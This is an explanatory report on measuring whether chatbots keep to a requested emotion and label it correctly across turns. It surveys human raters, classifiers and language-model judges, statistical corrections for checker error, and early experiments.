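# Emotion on request: how reliably chatbots express and label an emotion turn by turn

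## What does it mean to ask a chatbot for an emotion?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People wrote most of the text it learns from, so it can write like an angry, frightened or delighted person when asked. Developers ask for this when they build game characters, companions or practice patients for trainee therapists. Some also have the model label each message with an emotion, which other software can use to choose a facial expression or tone of voice.

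In an invented example, a developer instructs a chatbot to speak angrily throughout and to end every message with a tag naming its emotion. The user is in a good mood and has just painted a kitchen yellow. The chatbot replies, "You painted over solid oak? Who does that? It makes my blood boil," and adds the tag "anger". When the user laughs and mentions that the neighbours love it, the chatbot writes that the neighbours have no taste either and that the whole weekend was a stupid waste, again with the tag "anger". The user then describes the new curtains, and the chatbot replies, "Oh, those sound lovely with the yellow! Enjoy your new kitchen," but still adds the tag "anger".

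The *requested emotion* is the one the model is told to show, which in the kitchen conversation is anger throughout. The *expressed emotion* is the one that readers or a measuring tool find in the text, here anger twice and then joy. The *self-label* is the tag that the model itself attaches, here anger all three times. A *turn* is one message by one speaker, and a round is one turn by each speaker, so the conversation has six turns in three rounds.

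This report covers how chatbots behave and the internal signals that accompany that behaviour, and nothing in it depends on whether models feel anything. Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) point out in *AI with Emotions* that an observer has only speech and behaviour to go on, with other people as much as with machines.

### How the request reaches the model

The request usually sits in the *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the conversation. What happens next is simpler than many users suppose. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless: it keeps nothing from one call to the next, and the developer's software sends the full conversation again each time. (A feature now in beta can store the conversation for a few minutes, so that the software sends only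 the new messages.)

The model produces its reply from all this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on everything before it: the system prompt, the user's turns, the model's own earlier turns and the reply so far. By the third reply about the kitchen, the instruction to be angry is a sentence or two at the start of a text that also contains three cheerful messages from the user. The model's earlier angry replies are there too, but they count only as text. Developers can also insert "assistant" turns that Claude never wrote, so an experimenter can give the conversation an angry or cheerful history. On recent Claude models, they can add a system message partway through, with the same authority as the original, to repeat or change the request.

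The chatbot generates the emotion tag token by token, as it does the rest of the message. Unless a developer builds a separate check, nothing measures the emotion in the finished message. If the tag comes at the end, the chatbot bases it on the text above it, the instruction and the earlier tags. A tag at the start becomes part of the context from which the chatbot generates the message.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for a lasting mood inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found internal patterns for 171 emotion words, and these patterns followed whichever emotion was relevant to the current passage. They found no good evidence of a lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant character, though their method might have missed one. The model can also recover an emotion from earlier text when it needs one.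 This evidence suggests that the model works out a requested emotion again from the text as it writes.

### Six words or two scales

Most experiments describe emotion with a short list of categories. The usual list goes back to the psychologist Paul Ekman, who argued that people across cultures recognise six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy (or happiness), sadness and surprise. Psychologists still dispute how to classify emotions, but the six words are easy to put in a prompt and to use as tags. Researchers usually add "neutral" because much talk has no obvious emotion. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Select Emotion for Response via Personality-affected Emotion Transition*, assembled 6,510 three-line exchanges from the sitcom *Friends*. About 45% of the lines are labelled "neutral", 7% fear and 2% disgust, although one might expect more feeling in a comedy script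 than in a customer service chat.

The alternative is to place emotions on scales. *Valence* runs from unpleasant to pleasant and *arousal* from calm to excited. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, argued that emotion words form a circle when plotted on these two scales. Pleasure lies at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°, with the low-energy states in the bottom half.

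Wen and colleagues took their positions for the six basic emotions from ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977. The angles below follow from the valence and arousal figures. Dominance, in the last column, is a third scale from powerless to powerful.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Angle on the plane | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.81 | 0.51 | 32° | 0.46 |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.67 | 59° | −0.13 |
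| Fear | −0.62 | 0.82 | 127° | −0.43 |
| Anger | −0.51 | 0.59 | 131° | 0.25 |
| Disgust | −0.60 | 0.35 | 150° | 0.11 |
| Sadness | −0.63 | −0.27 | 203° | −0.33 |

Anger and fear are less than 4° apart because the plane measures only pleasantness (valence) and agitation (arousal), and both emotions are unpleasant and agitated. Fear is rated as the more agitated of the two, but its rating is for the word "terrified", which may exaggerate the gap. Plisiecki (2026), in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, placed emotions on the same scales using the wording of 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions. In those results the two nearly coincide, with anger at a valence of −0.45 and an arousal of 0.26, and fear at −0.44 and 0.29.

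An angry person differs from a frightened one mostly in feeling more power over the situation, which the dominance scale measures. *A Review of Emotion Recognition Using Physiological Signals* uses anger and fear to illustrate where two dimensions fail. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional*, a study of emotion words in three languages, ranks power and control above arousal in importance. It is less clear how much a third scale helps with written text. In Plisiecki's data, dominance had a correlation of 0.96 with valence, and anger and disgust showed more dominance than fear only after he removed the effect of valence. Dominance also does little to distinguish anger from disgust, which lie as close together on the plane as anger and fear do and have similar dominance.

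Surprise poses a different problem because it can be pleasant, like a party, or unpleasant, like a burst pipe, yet a single point on the plane has to represent both. Wen and colleagues count it as positive.

Either description can serve as a request. Ishikawa and Yoshino wrote a system prompt that tells the model to play a character in a state "described by Russell's Circumplex Model" and then gives two numbers between −1 and 1. In a second version, they replaced the numbers with an emotion word and told the model not to use that word. The numbers allow finer control, but they can't distinguish emotions with similar valence and arousal. One of the twelve states in the experiment was arousal 0.866 with valence −0.5, an angle of 120°. The table above places both fear and anger near that point, so a model could express either and satisfy the prompt. All twelve states were also the same distance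 from the centre, so the prompts varied the kind of emotion but not its strength.

There is some evidence that models organise emotion along similar lines internally. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis of variation among their 171 emotion patterns correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and the next at 0.66 with arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the analysis on a freely available model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The valence correlation held up (0.72). The arousal correlation was close to the original (0.67), but only with all 171 emotions and only late in the model's processing, and Hollowell declined to call it replicated. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports a circular arrangement much like Russell's, on axes fitted to a model's own ratings of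 27 emotion words. A good part of this structure probably comes from the way people use emotion words, since Hollowell found much of it already present in the fixed codes that the model assigns to tokens before it processes any context.

### Adherence, stability and label-text agreement

*Adherence* is the match between the requested and the expressed emotion in a turn. *Stability* is how little the expressed emotion changes from turn to turn while the request stays the same. *Label-text agreement* is the match between a turn's self-label and the emotion its text expresses.

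The simplest way to score all of them is to count. Three replies give three chances to adhere to the request, three chances for the tag to fit the text, and two transitions between replies, where the emotion can stay the same or change. The first row below is the kitchen conversation, and the others are variations on it. The request is for anger in every row.

| Expressed emotion | Self-labels | Adherence | Stability | Label-text agreement |
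|---|---|---|---|---|
| anger, anger, joy | anger, anger, anger | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| joy, joy, joy | joy, joy, joy | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| anger, anger, anger | neutral, neutral, neutral | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| anger, neutral, joy | anger, neutral, joy | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The chatbot in the second row ignored the instruction completely, yet it scores perfectly on stability and labeling. A researcher who measured only those would think it excellent. In the fourth row, the anger is gone by the second reply, but the tags change too, so software that picks a face from the tag would show one that suits the words. In the kitchen conversation, the same software would show a scowl with a compliment about curtains, because the tags match the request every time. Matching tags are therefore not evidence that the text expresses the requested emotion.

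The measures are not fully independent. If every reply expresses the requested category, the category cannot have changed, so perfect adherence implies perfect stability. But replies in the same category can still differ on the scales. If a model's replies went from furious to mildly irritated, a checker (the person or program that judges the expressed emotion) using the six categories would find anger throughout, while one using arousal would find a steady decline. Conversely, a model that answers a request for anger with panic fails by category but is only a few degrees off on the plane. Two experiments can therefore produce different results for the same conversation without either being wrong.

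### A reply that suits the user's mood

Researchers also use "emotionally consistent" in a different sense, to describe a reply that fits how the user feels. *Evaluator for Emotionally Consistent Chatbots* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way, and its example of a failure is a chatbot that answers "I feel sick today" with "that's great to hear".

One attempt to score chatbots' emotional replies automatically used two classifiers. The first picked out the user messages that carried emotion, and the chatbot replied to each of them. The same classifier then checked the reply, which earned 0.5 if it was neutral. Otherwise, the second classifier labeled both messages positive or negative, and the reply earned 1 if the labels matched and 0 if they did not. The chatbot's score was the average. On 141 turns of conversation collected from five people, Facebook's Blenderbot scored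 0.89 and Microsoft's DialoGPT scored 0.69. Both are small models by today's standards. The human replies scored 0.81, below Blenderbot.

Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between their evaluator and human ratings. That figure is what one gets from correlating just three pairs of averages, one pair each for the humans, Blenderbot and DialoGPT, which is very little data for validating a measure. The scoring rule is also cruder than the idea behind it. A reply that snaps at an angry user gets full marks because both messages are negative, while a reply that cheers up a sad user can get a zero.

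Even a perfect version of this test would not measure adherence to the instruction. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the replies in the kitchen conversation score 0, 0 and 1. The two angry replies fail because the user was happy, and the only reply that passes is the one that broke the instruction. An agent told to stay sad would likewise lose marks for following its developer's instruction whenever its user had good news, and would score higher if it dropped the role.

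## How can one tell which emotion a turn expresses?

The kitchen conversation came with its expressed emotions already labelled as anger, anger and joy. In a real experiment, the experimenter has to get these labels from people, from a classifier trained on labelled text, or from another language model. All three make errors, some large enough to be mistaken for a finding about the chatbot.

### Human raters

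A rater reads the turn, sometimes with the conversation before it, and chooses from a list of emotions. Depending on the study, raters may choose one emotion, choose several, or rate an emotion's strength. Typically three to five people label each text, and researchers keep the label the majority chose. This is the closest anyone can get to measuring expressed emotion directly, and researchers test the other methods against it. But readers often find different emotions in the same text.

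Raw percentages make their agreement look better than it is, because some matches are luck. If two raters each call 60% of turns neutral and spread the rest evenly over six emotions, they will match on about 39% of turns without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.40, kappa is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

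Kappa can mislead when nearly every turn carries the same emotion, as happens when a chatbot follows an instruction to stay angry. Suppose two raters judge whether each turn is angry, and each labels 90% of turns angry. Chance agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If the raters agree on 88% of turns, kappa is only 0.33, even though both found that the chatbot followed the instruction in 90% of turns.

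Kappas are low for ordinary dialogue even without this problem. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which four people each relabeled 200 lines sampled from standard dialogue collections. The original label counted as a fifth opinion, and kappa was averaged over all pairs. The average was 0.43 and 0.14 for two collections drawn from *Friends*, 0.29 for everyday conversations and 0.27 for acted ones. At least four of the five labels matched on only 35% of lines, and most of those lines were neutral. Fear, disgust and sadness appeared mainly on lines with weaker agreement.

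Raters disagree partly because a short line supports several readings. "You painted over solid oak? Who does that?" could be anger, surprise or disgust, and a rater allowed only one label has to drop the other two. Some emotions are also harder to label than others, even from a written description. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), annotators labelled written descriptions of how people in a conversation felt. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.533 overall, 0.529 for anger and 0.560 for surprise, but only 0.233 for disgust.

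Readers also bring different backgrounds to the text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people who had labelled the emotions in their own posts. Six strangers then labelled each post from the same list of 28 categories. The strangers' majority labels agreed poorly with the writers' own, as did the majority labels of five language models, with kappas from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

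Li and colleagues also report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of chosen labels that were right) with recall (the share of right labels that the rater chose). Strangers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.40. They were no more precise than the first group of strangers, but they chose half of the authors' labels, while those strangers chose 29%.

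A chatbot's turns have no author's label of this kind. Using the requested emotion as the label would assume the adherence that the experimenter set out to measure. A model told to be furious probably expresses the emotion more blatantly than a sitcom character or a stranger on social media, so raters may agree better on its turns than these figures suggest. To find out, an experimenter has to have several people label the same turns and publish how often they agreed.

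### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a fairly small model trained on thousands of human-labelled texts. It usually receives one turn without the surrounding conversation and returns a probability for each emotion on a fixed list. It takes little compute and always gives the same answer for the same text.

Ishikawa and Yoshino checked their chatbots' replies with a classifier that is right 58.9% of the time across 28 categories, although some of its errors are close to the correct category. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier with a reported accuracy of 66% on the six basic emotions, and treated its probability for the target emotion as a measure of how strongly the text expressed it. This is questionable because a high probability for anger reflects the classifier's confidence in the category, and a mildly irritated sentence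 can receive a high probability as easily as a furious one.

These accuracies come from human-written text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, write 1,000 tweets each for ten emotions. Classifiers trained on human text did poorly on these tweets, and classifiers trained on the models' tweets did poorly on human text. Alsadhan concludes that models encode emotion differently from people, but there are two other possible explanations. The models were not allowed to name the emotion, while people often do. Also, each tweet was labeled with the emotion in the prompt, so when a model failed to express that emotion, the failure counted as a classifier error. Whichever explanation is right, accuracy on human text is a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on a chatbot's text.

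### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

Even a good classifier distorts the score. Suppose a chatbot expresses the requested emotion in 90% of its turns. A six-category classifier labels 80% of turns correctly, whatever the emotion, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other five categories (4% each). The classifier correctly detects the requested emotion in 72% of all turns (0.9 × 0.8) and wrongly detects it in another 0.4% (0.1 × 0.04). Measured adherence is therefore 72.4%, although true adherence is 90%.

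Classifier errors affect measured stability more, because two labels have to be right. If a chatbot never changes its emotion, the classifier gives two successive turns the same label with probability 0.8² (both right) plus 5 × 0.04² (both wrong in the same way), or 0.648. The chatbot would therefore seem to change emotion at more than a third of the transitions.

If the error rates are known, the adherence formula can run backwards:

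true adherence = (measured adherence − false-positive rate) / (hit rate − false-positive rate)

The hit rate is how often the checker recognises the target emotion when it is there (0.80), and the false-positive rate is how often it reports the target when it is not (0.04). The true figure is therefore (0.724 − 0.04) / (0.80 − 0.04) = 0.684 / 0.76 = 0.9. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for language models that grade other models, but the algebra works for any checker. The paper also shows that the raw score can be too high as well as too low. With the classifier above, it is too high whenever true adherence is below one in six, because the false positives then outnumber the misses.

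The correction assumes that the error rates apply to the turns under test and that a single false-positive rate covers every turn that misses the target. Suppose the 10% of turns that weren't angry were all disgusted, and the classifier mistakes disgust for anger 40% of the time. The measured rate of anger would be 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76, which the formula, with its 4% false-positive rate, would correct to 0.95 instead of the true 0.90. The method also needs a correct label for every turn. Lee and colleagues take human judgement as the truth and assume that people agree or can settle their differences, which is a strong assumption for disgust.

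Estimating the classifier's error rates adds uncertainty to the corrected score. Suppose an experimenter has 1,000 turns to score and estimates the error rates from 100 angry turns and 100 others that people have labelled. The corrected adherence of 0.90 then has a 95% margin of error of about 0.10 either way, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Most of that uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled angry turns, so running the classifier on another 10,000 turns would hardly narrow the margin.

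Comparisons between chatbots are even less reliable. Suppose two models each express anger in 90% of turns, one by shouting and the other in cold, clipped sentences. If the classifier catches 90% of the shouting and 60% of the cold anger, the raw scores are 0.81 and 0.54. Correcting both with the average error rates from the earlier example gives 1.02, which is impossible, and 0.66. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data on exam questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, the hit rate minus the false-positive rate, which is the denominator of the correction formula, was 0.38 for biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for those by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, a shared correction ranked the worse model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the error rates separately for each model before sharing a correction,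 which takes much of the work that sharing was meant to save.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge a single turn, the whole conversation or even the instruction the chatbot was following, as long as it fits in the prompt. It can return one or more labels, numbers on a scale or a paragraph of reasons. This makes it much more flexible than a classifier, but it also means that small changes to the prompt change the measurement.

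The early studies used GPT-4. *From Text to Emotion* (Niu, Jaiswal and Mower Provost, 2024) compared it with BERT, an older and much smaller model, trained on human labels. GPT-4 was slightly ahead with seven emotions to choose from (F1 of 0.74 against 0.73) and well behind with 28 (0.38 against 0.52). But when four students saw texts on which GPT-4 and the original raters had chosen entirely different labels, they preferred GPT-4's 62% to 71% of the time, depending on the dataset. They liked GPT-4's descriptions in its own words even more, especially where the fixed list of emotions was short.

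In a larger follow-up, *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models* (Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues, 2024), 59 evaluators preferred GPT-4's labels to the human ones 62% of the time. This suggests that some of a judge's apparent errors are errors in the human labels. The evidence isn't decisive, because all three evaluators of a text agreed on which label was better only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

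The more useful result for designing a checker is about the list of labels. The researchers gave the same Reddit comments to three groups of people. One group chose from 11 emotions, one from 30, and one from a list that GPT-4 had shortened for each comment by removing the unlikely options.

| | 11 labels | 30 labels | Shortened by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments where raters felt restricted by the list | 33.5% | 11.6% | 13.9% |
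| Overlap between two raters' choices | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Seconds per comment | 18.0 | 25.0 | 17.4 |

The choice of emotion list changed the labels a good deal. The majority labels from the 11-emotion list and those from the 30-emotion list overlapped by only 0.15, where overlap is the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either. GPT-4 also included more emotions when the prompt placed the list beside the text and asked whether each emotion was possibly present than when the prompt asked it to select the ones that applied.

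Ben Khalifa and colleagues propose a similar judge that decides separately for each emotion whether it is plausible in context. The line about the oak can then count as both anger and surprise. This judge is also more lenient than one that must pick a single emotion, so adherence scores from the two can't be compared.

### Labels without the disagreement

The majority label doesn't show how sure people were. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models also reproduce the spread of human answers. They took 2,000 Reddit comments, deliberately including many on which people disagreed. Three to five people had labelled each comment, choosing from 28 categories. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B each labelled every comment 40 times at four settings of randomness. A fifth model, RoBERTa, had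 been trained on human labels from the same collection.

The study compares the distribution of human answers with the distribution of a model's answers using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the mean of the two distributions' distances from their average. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answers in common. If people split evenly between anger and sadness while a model always answers anger, the divergence is 0.31.

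The four language models averaged between 0.45 (Qwen) and 0.59 (Claude), and RoBERTa averaged 0.30. A panel of three to five people gives only a rough distribution, so a second human panel wouldn't score 0 either. The low correlation between the models' uncertainty and disagreement among people is a clearer sign of a problem. It was 0.20 to 0.24 for the language models and 0.47 for RoBERTa. An experimenter therefore can't ask a judge the same question 40 times and treat consistent answers as evidence that people would agree.

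The errors are also systematic. Every model except Qwen used "disapproval" far more often than people did and "neutral" less often. All four overused "anger" by 2 to 13 percentage points. A judge model with these biases would overrate a chatbot told to stay angry and could miss the point at which its anger faded into neutral talk.

Inoshita and colleagues tried to correct the mismatch by learning a curve for each emotion that converts the model's rates into human ones. This cut the divergence by 12% for GPT and Claude and 14% for Llama, but raised it slightly for Qwen, and all four models' divergence stayed well above RoBERTa's. A small trained classifier may still work better for a project with enough human labels from its own kind of text.

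How well a judge does depends heavily on the emotion. The table shows these results alongside the F1 scores that Ben Khalifa and colleagues obtained from Llama-70B on lines from *Friends*, with all the preceding dialogue in the prompt. The last column shows how closely each model's use of a label followed people's from comment to comment.

| Emotion | F1 of Llama-70B on *Friends* (Ben Khalifa and colleagues) | Correlation with human labels, four models on Reddit (Inoshita and colleagues) |
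|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| Surprise | 0.56 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Anger | 0.56 | 0.30 to 0.36 |
| Sadness | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.39 |
| Disgust | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.29 |
| Fear | 0.33 | 0.25 to 0.34 |

Llama and the other models in that test often labelled disgusted lines as anger or neutral, so if a chatbot seems worse at disgust than at joy, the judge may be responsible for part of the gap. Label names may also affect scores. Qwen-32B scored zero for joy on the *Friends* lines but 0.56 for happiness in another collection, which looks more like a mismatch of label names than an inability to recognise joy.

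Numerical scales don't solve the problem. Inoshita and colleagues tested four models on 2,000 sentences that people had rated numerically. The models' valence ratings correlated moderately with people's, at 0.49 to 0.67. The correlations were only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal, which an experimenter needs to see fury cooling, and dominance, which they need to tell anger from fear.

### Asking the person who wrote the turn

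In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had the writers label their own emotions. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as debt, pets and breakups. As they talked, they could tag any turn with one or more of 20 emotion words and a strength from 1 to 7, and afterwards they reviewed the tags turn by turn. Eleven newer models then predicted the tags for each turn without access to later turns.

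The models did badly, with F1 scores ranging from 0.106 for Qwen 2.5 72B to 0.141 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.140 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.133. Partial credit for near misses on the valence and arousal scales raised the scores to between 0.23 and 0.28. The list of tags contains near-synonyms such as "scared" and "afraid", which makes exact matches hard for anyone. In a pilot on seven of the conversations, three human raters scored between 0.17 and 0.19, and pairs of raters shared an average of only 22.5% of their tags.

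One of these raters was also the participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person matched 80.5% of their own earlier yes-or-no answers about how they had wanted the chatbot to behave, so even a writer's own answers are not a very reliable standard. For other people's conversations, the match was 73.4%.

AttuneBench's tags record what people felt, and someone can feel ashamed while typing a cheerful message. Judging whether a chatbot's reply reads as angry is easier, because it requires only the text. The benchmark's list of emotions also omits joy, sadness, disgust and surprise. AttuneBench therefore measures how well a model can infer a person's feelings from text, and its low scores shouldn't be taken as the error rate of a judge that checks whether a reply expresses the requested emotion.

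### Judges from the same family

Having a model check its own replies, or those of another model from the same company, is convenient but can bias the scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, and that GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly. Because a model's answers may deserve a higher score, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures the bias as the gap between a judge's score for its own answer and an independent reference judgement.

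Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't do much to stop a judge from favouring its own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a common pool, which carry no writing style, and the self-preference disappeared when names were hidden. The two results are consistent if judges respond to style, because the medical answers still had a recognisable style without the names.

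None of these experiments involved emotion labels, but the same favouritism could affect emotion labelling, because a judge relies mostly on style to identify an emotion. If a family of models expresses disgust in an odd way, a judge from that family will accept a chatbot's odd version even though human readers would not. AttuneBench offers some reassurance, because Claude Opus models were no better at predicting which replies people would prefer in conversations with older Claude models than in others, though only 13 conversations involved those older models. It is safer to have judges from several families score every chatbot, so that any favouritism shows up as a difference between judges.

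### One turn or the whole conversation

The last reply about the kitchen, "Oh, those sound lovely with the yellow! Enjoy your new kitchen", reads as joy on its own. After two tirades about the oak, a reader might well take it as sarcasm and label it anger, which would raise the adherence score from two out of three to three out of three.

Research on speech confirms that context matters. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that the amount of context changed both the labels people gave and the performance of classifiers that used those labels. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023) compared ratings of utterances heard in their original order with ratings of utterances heard in random order. Ratings made in the original order were closer to the speakers' own reports. For speakers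 who weren't under stress, the average gap between the raters' and speakers' arousal scores was 1.67 in the original order and 1.82 in random order. But raters with context agreed less with one another, perhaps because context influenced some more than others.

Adherence is usually better judged in context, because the user also reads each reply in context. Stability is harder to judge. A judge that has just labelled two turns as anger may carry the label over to the third, which would make the chatbot look steadier than it is, but a judge that sees only the third turn would miss any sarcasm that depends on the earlier ones.

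A judge that gets less accurate as a conversation grows can make a steady chatbot appear to drift. Besides predicting emotions, the models in AttuneBench answered yes-or-no questions about what the chatbot had done in each turn. Their agreement with the participants on these questions fell from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last, although their emotion predictions showed no such decline. To rule out judge error as the cause of apparent drift, an experimenter needs human labels from both early and late turns, and a separate error rate for each.

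## Can a model produce the requested emotion in a single reply?

The shortest test of adherence consists of one request, one message and one reply. Models usually pass it when the request names a common emotion and readers have only a few labels to choose from. Published scores still vary greatly, largely because experimenters have asked for different things and judged the replies in different ways.

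### Three early results

Chatbots could follow an emotion request to some extent before large language models. Huang and Zaïane (2018), in *Generating Responses Expressing Emotion in an Open-domain Dialogue System*, built small neural networks that took a line of dialogue and one of nine emotions and produced a reply. They had no large collection of labelled dialogue, so they trained a classifier on tweets and used it to label 11.3 million lines of subtitles as training data. They then used the same classifier to check whether the replies expressed the requested emotion. The best network's replies matched the request 78.2% of the time on average, with 95.1% for sadness, 92.5% for surprise, 86.0% for fear, 78.3% for disgust, 65.1% for anger and only 38.7% for joy. The classifier labelled many of the joyful replies as thankful, another of the nine emotions.

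In *Emotion Conditioned Creative Dialog Generation*, Alnajjar and Hämäläinen (2022) trained a version of DialoGPT on dialogue from one video game and tested it on lines from another. Five crowd workers saw each reply alongside the requested emotion and answered yes or no to whether the reply expressed it. The overall score was 0.6. One reply meant to be sad was "I'm sorry, but I don't have the time to talk right now."

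Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023), in *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) rewrite ten neutral sentences in each of six emotions. Three people labelled the 60 results, and their agreed label matched the requested emotion for 55 of them (91.7%). The paper reports 100% for anger, fear and love, 91% for surprise, 83% for joy and 80% for sadness. These can't all be success rates, because 91% is impossible with ten sentences per emotion. They are probably the share of sentences given each label that were meant to express that emotion. If so, 100% for anger means that every sentence labelled angry was meant to be angry, but some requests for anger may still have failed.

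The 78%, 60% and 92% figures don't show a trend, because the tasks differed. The 2018 and 2022 systems had to answer someone, while ChatGPT only had to rewrite a sentence and could name the emotion. For example, its angry version of a sentence about a grandmother's birthday includes "I am absolutely furious about it". The choice of labels also affects the results. A checker with nine options can mistake joy for thankfulness or love, while a crowd worker who is asked only "is this sad?" doesn't have to consider other emotions.

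The studies differ most in how they checked the emotion in each reply. Huang and Zaïane used the same classifier to label their training data and to check their networks' output, so the networks learned to write whatever it recognised. Its F1 on human tweets was only 0.54. Schaaff and colleagues also trained a classifier, which agreed with the human labels on 63% of the 60 sentences. ChatGPT scored 91.7% by the human labels, but would have scored between 55% and 72% by the classifier alone.

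### Twelve points on a circle

Ishikawa and Yoshino ran a more systematic test on nine models. They asked each model ten open questions, such as "What does freedom mean to you?" and "How do you feel about the unpredictability of the weather?". Each model answered every question in all twelve emotional states, spaced 30° apart on Russell's circle, giving 120 replies per model. The main experiment used the numeric version of the prompt, which includes an instruction to reply in a few sentences.

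The researchers checked the replies with their 28-category classifier, which is independent of all nine models and was trained on GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments. To compare its labels with the requests, they matched each emotion to one or two of the words that Russell had placed on the circle. Some matches were loose, such as "frustrated" for disgust and "aroused" for surprise. They left out "neutral" because it has no direction, so the score cannot directly penalise a reply that expresses no emotion.

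The score is the *cosine similarity* between the requested and the detected emotion. Both points lie at distance 1 from the centre, so it is simply

cosine similarity = (requested valence × detected valence) + (requested arousal × detected arousal)

Suppose the request is for valence −0.5 and arousal 0.866, an angle of 120°. The classifier labels the reply as plain displeasure, at 180°, with valence −1 and arousal 0. The score is (−0.5 × −1) + (0.866 × 0) = 0.5, the same as for any reply 60° off target. A perfect match scores 1, a reply 90° off scores 0, and the opposite emotion scores −1.

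Small errors lower this score only slightly, with a 30° error reducing it by just 0.13. In the study's layout, fear and disgust are about 24° apart, so a model that answered a request for fear with disgust would score 0.91. Ishikawa and Yoshino describe an average of 0.5 as a typical error of 60°, but a model would also average 0.5 if three quarters of its replies matched the requested emotion exactly and the rest expressed the exact opposite.

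The table gives the average for each model. The middle column is a rough correction for the classifier's errors, and the last column shows results for the version of the prompt that includes emotion words.

| Model | Request in numbers | Corrected for the classifier | Request in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.542 | 0.80 | 0.434 |
| GPT-4 turbo | 0.530 | 0.78 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.528 | 0.78 | 0.555 |
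| Command R+ | 0.456 | 0.67 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.439 | 0.65 | 0.270 |
| GPT-4o | 0.420 | 0.62 | 0.439 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.319 | 0.47 | 0.589 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 0.147 | 0.22 | 0.524 |

Ishikawa and Yoshino use a baseline of 0.061, roughly what a model might score if its replies had nothing to do with the request. Every model scored higher, although GPT-3.5 turbo did so only slightly.

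When the researchers ran the classifier on 3,821 Reddit comments whose emotion people had already labelled, the average similarity between the classifier's label and the right one was 0.680. A model that followed every request perfectly would therefore be expected to score about 0.68 rather than 1, and GPT-4's 0.542 looks a good deal better by that standard.

The correction in the table uses the formula for the cosine of a sum. If a model misses the target emotion by an angle α and the classifier misreads the reply by an angle β, the score is cos(α + β), or cos α cos β − sin α sin β. If the two errors are independent and the classifier errs equally in both directions, the second term averages out to zero. The average score is then the model's average cosine multiplied by the classifier's, which is 0.680, so dividing by 0.680 gives the model's own average. For GPT-4 this is 0.80, equivalent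 to a constant error of about 37°, compared with 57° before the correction.

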